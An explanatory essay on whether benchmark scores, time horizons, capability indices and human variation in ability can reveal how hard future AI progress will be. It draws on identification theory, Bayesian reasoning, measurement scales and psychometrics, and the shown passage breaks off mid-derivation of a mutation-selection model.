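# What human and AI performance data can and cannot show about the difficulty of future AI progress

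## What it takes for data to reveal how hard progress is

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) depend heavily on how much work it will take to build more capable systems. Outsiders can seldom measure that work directly, so they infer it from performance. Some point to the gap between an average person and a genius, some to the fact that evolution produced intelligence at all, and others to rising scores on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks for AI systems) or to the gaps between models on a public leaderboard. These are all facts about how well people or machines perform, and it takes a further argument to infer from them how hard the next gain will be.

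In econometrics, identification theory is the study of whether even unlimited data of a given kind could answer a question. Charles Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, distinguished this from statistical inference, which deals with the errors that come from having a limited sample. The distinction matters for AI because people often respond to doubts about a forecast by collecting more of the same data, which cannot help with some questions.

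### Several meanings of "hard"

The difficulty of progress is how much research labour, computing power or time a further gain in AI capability takes. It differs from item difficulty, which is test designers' term for how hard a single question is for the people or systems taking the test.

*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) uses the answers of 29 models to estimate the difficulty of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions across many disciplines. The method places models and questions on one scale, so that a model has an even chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its own ability. The estimates run from −2.06 to 5.67. Engineering questions have a median of 1.65, against about 0.10 for computer science and for the humanities and social sciences. This gap doesn't show that progress in engineering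 will take more resources, because the calculation includes no data on what developers spent. A week's work on reading diagrams might raise the engineering scores, while the last few humanities questions might take another year to solve. A model can also improve substantially while its score barely moves, if the test has few questions in the range where it improved, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out.

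AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* also distinguishes a scale of performance from a scale of the effort needed to build a machine that performs at a given level. A small difference on one scale may correspond to a large difference on the other.

Even setting test questions aside, "hard" can mean that a capability is impossible, that it is far off, or that it would take a lot of resources to reach, and people confuse these meanings. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined a well-known argument that human evolution shows human-level AI to be feasible within this century, and set out its steps. It starts from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence. Three conditional steps follow: if evolution produced it, then producing it was not hard for evolution; if it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers; and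 if it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long. The starting fact shows only that human-level intelligence is possible. Conclusions about the resources or time needed depend on the three conditional steps, any of which could fail while the others hold.

How soon a gain arrives depends on how many people work on it as well as how much work it needs. Suppose a gain needs 10,000 researcher-years and the work divides evenly. Then 1,000 researchers would take ten years and 10,000 would take one. A gain that needs little work may also stay decades away because nobody is working on it. Knowing when a gain will arrive therefore tells us how much work it needs only if we also know how much effort goes in each year.

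### What unlimited data can settle

Suppose someone wants to know a number a, but their only instrument gives noisy measurements of a + b, where b is also unknown. One reading is 9.7 and the next is 10.4, but the average of a million readings is very close to 10. This shows that a + b = 10, but a could still be any number. It could be 3 if b is 7, 9 if b is 1, or −40 if b is 50. Another million readings would make the estimate of the sum more precise without narrowing the possible values of a.

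Two accounts of the world are observationally equivalent if they predict exactly the same data. For example, if the data reveal only the sum of a and b, then "a is 3 and b is 7" and "a is 9 and b is 1" are observationally equivalent. Lewbel (2018) builds the general definition of identification on this idea in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of more than two dozen uses of the word. Let θ be the unknown quantity and φ be everything that unlimited data of the available type could establish. Then θ is identified if, under the stated assumptions, no two different values of θ are compatible with the same φ. In the example, θ is a and φ is the sum, so a is not identified. Assuming unlimited data ensures that whatever remains unknown cannot be blamed on a small sample, as the economist Tjalling Koopmans explained in 1949.

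If we also assume that neither number is negative, then given the same readings, a must lie between 0 and 10. This is partial identification, in which data and assumptions narrow a quantity to a range without fixing its value. If we have reason to believe that b is at least 6, the range for a shrinks further, to between 0 and 4. If we instead assume that a and b are equal, a must be 5. An instrument that measured b alone would also determine a, and would be easier to trust than that assumption. Lewbel gives an example from household budgets. If a survey establishes that families spend an average of 30% of their budgets on food, the share spent on clothing must lie between 0 and 70%, and a larger survey of food spending will not narrow that range.

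In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) writes that assumptions plus data yield conclusions. Under what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions become stronger. Anyone can get an exact answer by assuming enough, so it is useful to check how much of the answer remains when we drop the least defensible assumption.

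His treatment of missing data illustrates this with numbers and carries over easily to AI. If laboratories publish the results of 80% of their training runs, and 60% of the published runs beat the previous model, then the published successes make up 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, of all runs. The hidden runs make up another 20%, and they could all be failures or all be successes, so the true share of runs that beat the previous model lies between 48% and 68%. The width of this range equals the share of runs that are hidden, so a tenfold increase in the number of runs would leave it at 20 points if laboratories went on hiding one in five.

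The 60% that most analysts would report is right only if hidden runs succeed as often as published ones. That is a poor assumption, because laboratories have strong reasons to publish their successes. A weaker assumption, that hidden runs succeed no more often than published ones, gives a range of 48% to 60%, which is less precise than a single estimate but still informative.

Ranges from different sources can also be combined into a narrower one. In another of Manski's examples, data on the patients of three clinicians put the probability of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the true probability is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three ranges, which leaves 0.5 to 0.6. The narrowest of the original ranges doesn't affect this result, and the widest sets the lower limit. Several weak kinds of evidence about AI might combine in the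 same way, but only if they concern the same quantity. A range for how hard intelligence was to evolve, for example, can't be combined directly with a range for what the next model will cost.

### How data fall short

Data can fail to answer a question for reasons that call for quite different remedies.

In the case of the sum, more data of the same kind never help, and AI testing has a close parallel. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) considers contests in which one model writes a question and criticises another model's answer. If the answer survives the criticism, the question may have been easy, or the critic may have missed a real error. In the first case, the estimate of the question-writer's skill should fall and that of the answerer's should rise. In the second, the estimate of the critic's skill should fall instead. The recorded outcome is the same in both cases,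 so no number of contests can separate skill at writing questions from skill at finding errors without some outside signal of which answers are wrong. The paper merges the two skills into a single score, which works for ranking models but does not distinguish the skills.

In other cases, the data are the right kind but too few or too noisy. If a model answers half of a 100-question test correctly, the standard error of its score is about 5 percentage points; with 10,000 comparable questions, it falls to half a point. Lewbel describes a related problem, weak identification, in which the data determine a quantity in principle but contain so little information about it that the usual error estimates are misleading. This problem can be serious with 100 observations and disappear with 1,000. Waiting for more data can therefore help. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) simulated a sudden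 doubling in the pace of capability growth and found that its method, which infers capability from scores on many benchmarks, could detect the change within two to three months. Detecting such a change would establish that measured capability was growing faster, but further months of scores would not show whether gains had become cheaper or laboratories had started spending more.

Another problem is filtering, where part of the data is removed before anyone sees it. The standard example is the statistician Abraham Wald's study of damage to aircraft in the Second World War. Only planes that came home could be inspected, so the holes in them marked the places where a plane could be hit and keep flying. Inspecting more returning planes would not have removed this bias. The evolution of intelligence is an extreme case, since only planets where intelligence arose have anyone on them to ask how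 easily it arises. Filtering is strictly a kind of identification problem, as the hidden training runs illustrate, but it deserves separate attention because knowing how the filter works can make it possible to correct for it. For example, someone who knows how many planes left, how many were lost and how enemy fire was distributed can work out a great deal about the missing planes.

### How far evidence should move a belief

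Identification theory is about what the data exclude. Much of the evidence about AI excludes nothing and still makes some accounts a little more probable than others. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising beliefs, covers these cases. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* entry uses for a pair of competing hypotheses, it reads:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

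The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. The evidence enters nowhere else.

Suppose benchmark scores would rise steadily in 60% of cases where progress is easy and 50% of cases where it is hard. A steady rise then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.5, or 1.2, in favour of easy progress. Someone who began with even odds should move to 1.2 to 1, which is a probability of about 55% that progress is easy. A ratio of 10 would move the same person to 91%, while a ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged wherever they started.

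The common claim that a body of data is uninformative about the difficulty of progress is strictly true only at a ratio of exactly 1, when the data are equally probable whether progress is easy or hard. A ratio of 1.2 is still weak evidence. AI Impacts argues that people would differ noticeably in ability however hard it was to improve on the human brain, so human variation supports few conclusions about AI. This argument supports a ratio near 1, and the group carefully words its conclusion to match ("we cannot infer very much").

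Small likelihood ratios can accumulate, because the ratios of independent observations multiply. Ten independent observations with a ratio of 1.2 each have a combined ratio of about 6.2, which raises a probability of 50% to 86%. But the results of ten benchmarks that test the same models in the same year share most of their causes, so together they may provide little more evidence than one.

The likelihood ratios are seldom known precisely. Estimating how probable a score curve would be if progress were hard requires assumptions about how fast spending grew and what the benchmark measures. When those assumptions are uncertain, a range is more honest than a single ratio. If the ratio could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.5, even odds become a probability between 44% and 60%, so the evidence could point in either direction.

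In the limiting case, observational equivalence, two accounts give the same probability to every possible set of data, so the ratio of those probabilities is always 1. In the example of the sum, with both numbers at zero or above, the readings rule out a = 12 but don't change anyone's odds between a = 3 and a = 9. Two people with different starting beliefs about where a lies between 0 and 10 can still disagree however many readings they share. When a Bayesian forecast about AI is much narrower than the range the data allow, the extra precision comes from the forecaster's starting beliefs.

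### Testing a claim about difficulty

All this suggests a way to test any argument that uses performance data to show how hard progress is. The first step is to state exactly what the argument claims, including whether the claim is about whether progress is possible, how near it is, or what resources it would take. The second is to construct an alternative explanation that fits the same data but in which the claim is false. The third is to ask what further measurement or assumption would distinguish between the two.

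One objection is that an inventive person can always think of another explanation that fits the data, and scientists don't usually let that stop them from drawing conclusions. Many would choose the simplest explanation, and the philosopher Richard Swinburne has argued that simplicity is itself evidence of truth. Manski knows of no serious foundation for this belief, and he sees no need to pick one hypothesis when several fit. Bayes' theorem offers a reasonable compromise, since simplicity and plausibility can go into the starting odds. The rival hypothesis that every laboratory has faked every score gets very low odds and can be ignored. But if informed people take a rival seriously and the data do not count against it, the case for the original claim rests on something other than the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that even defeating every known rival does not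 make a hypothesis probable, because an explanation nobody has thought of yet may do better.

Research on algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in what developers get from a given amount of computing power, illustrates the test. Nobody observes this progress directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually estimate it as the growth in capability that growth in computing power does not explain. In a simple form of the conventional model, capability C is the product of algorithmic quality A and computing power T, so C = A × T. The claim to test is that better algorithms would keep raising capability at the same rate if computing power stopped growing.

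The paper offers an alternative to the conventional model as an extreme case. In this alternative, better algorithms raise capability in proportion only while computing power (T) is larger than algorithm quality (A). Past that point, capability stays at T². If T is 100 and A is 5, both models give a capability of 500, and if A rises to 50, both give 5,000. But if A reaches 1,000 while T stays at 100, the conventional model gives 100,000 and the alternative gives 10,000. In the alternative, better algorithms would then add nothing more at that level of computing power. Because the two models match whenever T is larger than A, even a perfect record of the most advanced models from those years would not show which of these futures to expect.

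Training at small scale would distinguish the two models. With T at only 10, raising A from 10 to 50 multiplies capability by five in the conventional model and does nothing in the rival. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) used experiments and theory to break past gains down by innovation, and its results fit something closer to the rival model. Two innovations whose benefits depend on scale account for 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured logarithmically. They were the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Because the computing budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, earlier studies that measured algorithmic progress per year could easily have attributed gains to the passage of time when they depended on scale.

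That is strong evidence against the conventional model, but it does not establish the pessimistic forecast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also raises the possibility that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing and looked for algorithms to suit it. If budgets stopped growing, they might look for and find improvements that need no extra scale. Experiments on past algorithms fit this explanation as well as they fit the pessimistic one. Telling the two apart would require studying what researchers discover when their computing budgets stay flat for several years.

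## Capability scales and the shape of score distributions

The equation C = A × T treats capability as an amount, so a model at 10,000 has ten times as much as a model at 1,000. A test score ten times higher doesn't by itself show ten times the capability. Claims that human ability covers a narrow range, that AI progress is accelerating, or that a new model is a big leap all depend on the sizes of gaps between scores, which change with the choice of scale.

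### Order and distance

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show that the runner in second place beat the runner in third, but not by how many seconds. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one task took twice as long as another. Time, money and weight are measured on ratio scales.

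Suppose the best AI systems of three successive years score 1, 2 and 3 on a test, so progress looks steady. If the scores are only ordinal, any rescaling that keeps their order is just as faithful to the data. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score gives 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The yearly gains are then 4.7 and 12.7, so progress appears to accelerate even though the systems are the same. Taking logarithms of the original scores instead gives 0, 0.69 and 1.10, and progress appears to slow down.

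Some comparisons hold however the levels are relabelled, as long as their order is kept. The third system beats the second on all three scales. The gain from year one to year three is larger than the gain from year one to year two because it includes that smaller gain. A rival laboratory that reaches level 2 a year after the leader did is a year behind, whatever number level 2 is given. But the order alone can't determine which of two gaps is larger when neither contains the other, and most claims about leaps and accelerations compare such gaps.

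IQ scores follow a bell curve because test makers scale them that way. They rank each person's raw total against a reference sample, then assign the score that someone of that rank would have on a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A person who outscores 84% of the sample gets 115, and one who outscores 97.7% gets 130. The scores form a bell curve even if the distribution of the underlying ability has two humps or a long tail. Few people score above 130 by definition, so the thinning of the curve there does not show that each further step in ability is harder to achieve.

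### Item response theory

Item response theory is the standard method in psychometrics for turning right and wrong answers into a scale of ability, and it lies behind the estimates for Humanity's Last Exam described above. Its simplest version gives the probability that someone answers an item correctly as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The probability is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher.

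Because the formula contains the difference θ − b, it seems to put ability on an interval scale. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by e^θ shows that the difference is optional:

P(correct) = e^θ / (e^θ + e^b) = A / (A + B), where A = e^θ and B = e^b

Suppose three models released a year apart have θ = 1, 2 and 3. On a question with b = 2, the first formula gives them a 27%, 50% and 73% chance of answering correctly. The second formula gives the same chances, with B = 7.4 and A = 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The formulas agree for every model and question, so they are observationally equivalent, even though a linear trend in θ is an exponential trend in A.

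Adding one unit to θ multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 on every question, and doubling A doubles them. But doubling the odds may not always represent the same amount of capability. Going from 50% to 67% correct doubles the odds, and so does going from 99% to 99.5%. A user who checks every answer would notice the first change and probably miss the second, but the second halves the number of failures, which may determine whether the system can be used without supervision.

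### When a change of scale reverses a ranking

A change of scale can reverse which of two groups has the higher average without changing the order of any two individuals. Suppose one laboratory has two models that both score 2, and another has models that score 1 and 2.8. The first laboratory has the higher average, 2 against 1.9. If every score is exponentiated, the averages become 7.4 and 9.6, and the second laboratory has the higher one.

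The economists Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, worked out when this can happen. They studied surveys in which people call themselves very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, but they describe their critique as purely statistical, and it carries over to test scores. Every scale gives the same ranking of two groups' averages only if one group has at least as large a share of its members above every level as the other does. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. Bond and Lang proved that if two groups have distributions of the same standard form, such as the normal or the logistic, and their spreads differ at all, then dominance fails. With means m₁ and m₂ and spreads s₁ and s₂, the two cumulative curves cross at

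u* = (m₂s₁ − m₁s₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

and some increasing transformation reverses the averages. Only exactly equal spreads prevent this, and estimates from real data are almost never exactly equal.

The transformations can be simple. If happiness X is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, the average of e^(cX) is e^(cm + c²s²/2). The exponent multiplies the mean by c and the variance by c²/2, so when c is large enough, the group with the wider spread has the higher average. If that group already had the higher average, −e^(−cX) gives it the lower one when c is large enough, because it stretches the bottom of the scale instead of the top.

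Bond and Lang applied this to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that gave poor families vouchers to move to low-poverty areas. Assuming normal distributions, they estimated an average happiness of 0.60 for families offered the vouchers and 0.44 for the control group, which had the wider spread (0.79 against 0.63). Multiplying everyone's happiness by 1.33 before exponentiating makes the averages equal, and a larger multiplier makes the control group's average higher.

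Under these conditions, a reversing scale always exists, but it may be implausible. American women's happiness appeared to fall relative to men's between the 1970s and the 2000s. To reverse that finding, Bond and Lang needed a scale that puts everyone who answered "very happy" within a range of 0.02 units and 5% of people more than 250 units below them. They replied that this scale fits the survey answers as well as any other. They are right, so any reason to reject it must come from outside the survey. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), which reviews the debate that followed, cites some outside evidence that the relation between how people feel and what they report appears close to linear. Nobody has comparable evidence about how benchmark scores relate to capability.

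Scores can predict other things and still be ordinal. School test scores predict wages and employment, as Bond and Lang point out, but they only rank students and don't measure how far apart they are.

### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark covers a small stretch of ability, with weaker models all scoring near zero and stronger ones all scoring near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* joins 38 benchmarks into one capability scale for 179 models, using 1,324 scores. It treats a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats a single question:

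score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−x) from the earlier formula, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared if a chain of shared benchmarks and models connects them.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does dividing all of them by 10 while multiplying every slope α by 10. The paper fixes both by convention, setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI, the research group behind most of the work, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.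 These choices are harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, because a gap that is twice as large as another stays twice as large after any shift or rescaling.

The choice of capability scale is a less visible convention that matters more, because it determines whether progress looks linear or exponential. Since 2023, the capability of the best models has risen by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). If we replace capability C with A = e^C and difficulty D with B = e^D, the model becomes score = A^α / (A^α + B^α). It predicts exactly the same scores, but the trend is now growth of 73% a year. The scores therefore show that models have improved, and by how much relative to particular tests, but not that the improvement was linear.

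The same freedom affects a popular dispute about GPT-5. Many people found it a smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3, but the paper estimates that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger. The top row of this table gives the paper's estimates, from a fit that includes older models. The other rows transform those estimates and fit the benchmark scores equally well.

| Scale | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Size of later jump relative to earlier one |
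|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.01 | 1.62 | 2.61 | 1.6 times |
| e^C | 2.75 | 5.05 | 13.60 | 3.7 times |
| −e^(−C) | −0.364 | −0.198 | −0.074 | 0.75 times |

The paper suggests that the public underrated the later jump because many notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and it warns that data on the early models are sparse. Both points are reasonable, but users may also have been judging by something like the bottom row, in which case more benchmark scores would not show that they were wrong.

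The S-shaped curve is a choice, and the paper also tested a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The straight line fitted about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. A rise from 85% to 95% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 60% on the straight line, but three times as much on the S-curve.

Evidence of acceleration depends just as much on the choice of scale. A search for a bend in the trend found one in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A scale that doubled the distances between capability levels below the one reached then would make the trend nearly straight. Claims about time hold up better, because relabelling the levels changes the size of a gap in units but not the time it represents. When the paper appeared, the ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of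 progress at 0.55 units a year.

Epoch AI claims a little more than the scores support when it writes that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. Researchers could test this claim by asking users to compare pairs of models and checking whether equal gains impress them equally. Epoch AI also cautions that other quantities need not be linear in its index. For example, at the index's launch, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, which measures AI ability in hours.

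### Putting hours on the scale

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's method ignores how long the model itself takes, so a model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

To construct the measure, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person a few seconds (picking out which of four files is a shell script), and the longest takes about 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total, and the successful ones set the length of each task. AI models then attempted the same tasks. For each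 model, the researchers fitted a curve relating its probability of success P to the human time t:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

A higher α means a stronger model, and β is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when the right-hand side is zero, so its horizon is t = 2^(α/β). With α = 6 and β = 1, the horizon is 64 minutes, and the chance of completing a 128-minute task is 27%. Horizons at 80% success were roughly a fifth as long as those at 50%.

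This is item response theory with one change. Statisticians usually infer an item's difficulty from test-takers' answers, but here difficulty is the time people take to complete the task. The best models of early 2025 had horizons of around 50 minutes. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put public models at up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

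For models with both measurements, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the horizon in minutes is approximately exp(3.69C − 4.58), a fit that explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 corresponds to just under 4 minutes and GPT-5's 2.65 to about 3 hours. A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, so the horizon doubles roughly every four months. Linear growth in the capability index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, and people who accept the same results may expect gradual change if they look only at the index or an explosion if they look only at horizons. The fit does not show how long either trend will continue.

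### The argument that capability has no good axis

In *General capability* (August 2026), Gregory Lewis argued that none of these charts has a vertical axis that measures AI capability. Getting from a score to capability takes two inferences, from the score to the trait the test measures and from that trait to what people care about. Positive correlations at both steps are enough to conclude that one model is probably better than another, but concluding how much better requires both relationships to be close to laws of nature. In football, for example, a stopwatch measures running speed exactly, and faster players tend to be better, but nobody thinks a player who runs 10% faster is 10% better at football.

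According to Lewis, designers of capability scales face a dilemma. They can use only questions that all respond to ability in the same way, which yields a sound interval scale for the odds of answering such questions correctly, but not for capability. Or they can drop the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, but then they can only rank the models. The Epoch Capabilities Index falls between the two. Lewis acknowledges that the problem has a limited effect on the index's charts in practice. Replacing each model's index value with its rank gives a correlation of about 0.97 and a similar-looking chart. But rank is a bad measure of progress, because a laboratory that released a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one would raise the top rank by 100 instead of 1 and end up with the same model.

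Lewis sees a similar problem with time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that 426-minute increase would mean a single version upgrade had added more capability than the whole previous history of AI, which Lewis finds absurd. He suggests instead that the time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task becomes harder for them, which agrees with psychological research on how long people take to answer test questions. Exponential growth in horizons could then reflect how human completion times rise with difficulty, while AI ability grows steadily.

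The numbers in his example are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, because METR's tasks had become too easy to measure it precisely. But his point doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because whenever a quantity doubles steadily, the latest doubling adds more than all the earlier doublings combined. This is also true of computing capacity during a boom, and nobody finds it absurd there. It seems absurd here only if hours are treated as units of capability, so his argument works against that reading but not against the hour measurements themselves.

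### Real units for narrower quantities

The best reply to Lewis is therefore to stop trying to measure capability in general and use a scale with its own units. An hour of skilled work, a dollar and a computing operation each mean the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Anyone can exponentiate a time horizon, but the result is no longer in hours. Whether horizons doubled in four months doesn't depend on how we define capability. Education researchers took this approach earlier. The Lexile system ties reading ability to an external scale of text, and Bond and Lang converted school test scores into the wages pupils could later expect. Bond and Lang also warned that conclusions may depend on which outcome anchors the scale, and asked why one wouldn't study the outcome directly. Doing so often makes sense for AI. For example, a company that wants to know whether models make software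 cheaper should measure the cost of its software.

A time horizon depends on whose completion times are used to measure task length. On a set of METR's own programming issues, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This is expected if the errors are roughly constant multiples, since multiplying every horizon by the same number does not change the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would change it, which could happen if, for instance, METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals. Testing for this would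 require data on who attempted which tasks.

The benchmark horizon also depends on which tasks the test includes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from the capability index with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark horizon is still informative, but this gap means that "27 hours" describes well-specified tasks with checkable answers, not typical research.

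Equal multiples of human time also do not represent equal steps for AI systems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They estimated task difficulty, not what developers spent on either step.

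Lewis himself recognises that money has advantages as a measure, since what customers will pay for an upgraded model shows what the upgrade is worth to them. But the price also reflects competition between sellers. Computing power is the closest measure of the difficulty of progress, because it is one of the inputs that developers pay for. Within families of models that share a training method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates capability C to training compute F by C = k ln F + b, and finds an average k of 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models. At that value, gaining 0.55 units without changing the method would take e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26 times as much computing power. This estimate is rough, since the family with the highest k implies 16 times and the one with the lowest implies nearly 100. Developers also change their methods, so a year's progress takes less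 extra computing power than this, and research makes up part of the difference.

The effort needed to get from one capability level to another doesn't depend on how the levels are numbered, but the effort per point does. Suppose it took 100 researcher-years to get from level 1 to level 2, and another 100 to get from level 2 to level 3. On this scale, each point took the same effort. If we exponentiate the scale, replacing each level x with e^x, the gains become 4.7 and 12.7 points. The effort per point then falls from about 21 researcher-years to 8, and progress seems to be getting easier. A claim that progress is becoming harder should therefore specify the steps it compares, such as doublings of the time horizon on a fixed set of tasks, because counting researcher-years per index point may lead to the opposite conclusion from the same history.

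## The spread of human ability

People often judge AI progress by the gap between an ordinary person and a genius. If crossing that gap takes little work, AI systems could surpass the best people soon after matching ordinary ones, and governments and employers would have little time to adjust. If it takes decades of work, they would have plenty of warning.

### The narrow-band argument

*My Childhood Role Model* (2008), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, contrasts two scales of intelligence. The first runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein and covers everyone we meet in daily life. On the second, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left-hand end, and the line continues far to the right. Yudkowsky argues that the gap between the two people looks large only because we never deal with minds outside that range. Both people have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus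 and a cerebellum, and their genetic differences are minor "engine tweaks". Their brains are far more like each other than like a chimpanzee's.

Yudkowsky's essay describes the distance between brain designs but does not forecast how fast AI will cross it. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander spelled out what the argument seems to imply for AI. If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and of Einstein the next day.

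The argument from anatomy to that forecast has several steps. Human brains are nearly identical in design, so little design work separates a dull brain from a brilliant one. Engineers who can build a machine as capable as the dull brain will therefore need little extra work to match the brilliant one, and will do it quickly. The argument uses the difference in structure between two brains to estimate the work needed to get from one level of performance to the other.

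Human performance varies a great deal. The research group AI Impacts cites a 1957 finding that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. AI Impacts acknowledges that these differences may owe as much to training and persistence as to general ability.

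Comparisons with animals don't settle how wide the human range is, because they depend on the choice of scale. Alexander looked at the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2).

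### Better copies of the same design

Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, accepted that human brains are very similar but rejected the conclusion about AI. The smartest people may have better copies of the same brain design.

She compared this to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach a few hundred miles per hour and others barely crawl. A rocket car that is slow because of a broken fuel tank already contains nearly all the design work that a fast one needs. Repairing it might take an afternoon, while turning an early motor car of the same speed into a rocket car might take two centuries. An amateur whose home-made car is almost as fast as the slowest rocket car could therefore still be a long way from matching the fastest.

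Grace's more extreme example is a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI outperformed dead people long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it would soon outperform living people. One reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed, and replied that bright and dull brains must also differ in important ways that aren't visible in their structure.

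Much then depends on whether an AI system at the level of a dull person is more like the broken rocket car or the early motor car. The same reader also suggested that computers might quickly become better copies of whatever design they have. Grace answered that the most advanced AI system is by definition the best that anyone has designed, and that a heavily funded field would be unlikely to have an excellent design and only broken copies of it. This answer is mostly convincing. Developers do sometimes get a better system from the same design by training it with more computing power, but in the Llama estimates above, a year's typical gain would take about 26 times as much computing power if the method stayed the same.

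### Why mutation produces a spread

The rocket cars show that the narrow-band argument can fail. Grace and AI Impacts also make a stronger claim, that people would differ noticeably in ability however hard it was to improve on the human brain. Their reason is that so many genes affect intelligence that new mutations keep damaging some of them, and natural selection can't remove the damage as fast as it appears. This is an older idea from population genetics. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* recounts how the psychologist Lars Penke and colleagues used it to explain why selection had not made everyone equally intelligent.

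A simple model makes the argument precise. Suppose that n places in the genome affect a mental ability, and that a mutation at any of them lowers it. Let μ be the probability that a given copy of one of these places mutates in a generation. Let hs be the proportion by which one copy of the harmful variant reduces a carrier's expected number of children. (Geneticists write this as a product because s is the cost of carrying two copies and h is the fraction of that cost that a single copy imposes.)

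If a harmful variant has frequency q, mutation raises q by about μ each generation and selection lowers it by about hs × q. The frequency settles where the two balance:

μ = hs × q, so q = μ / (hs)

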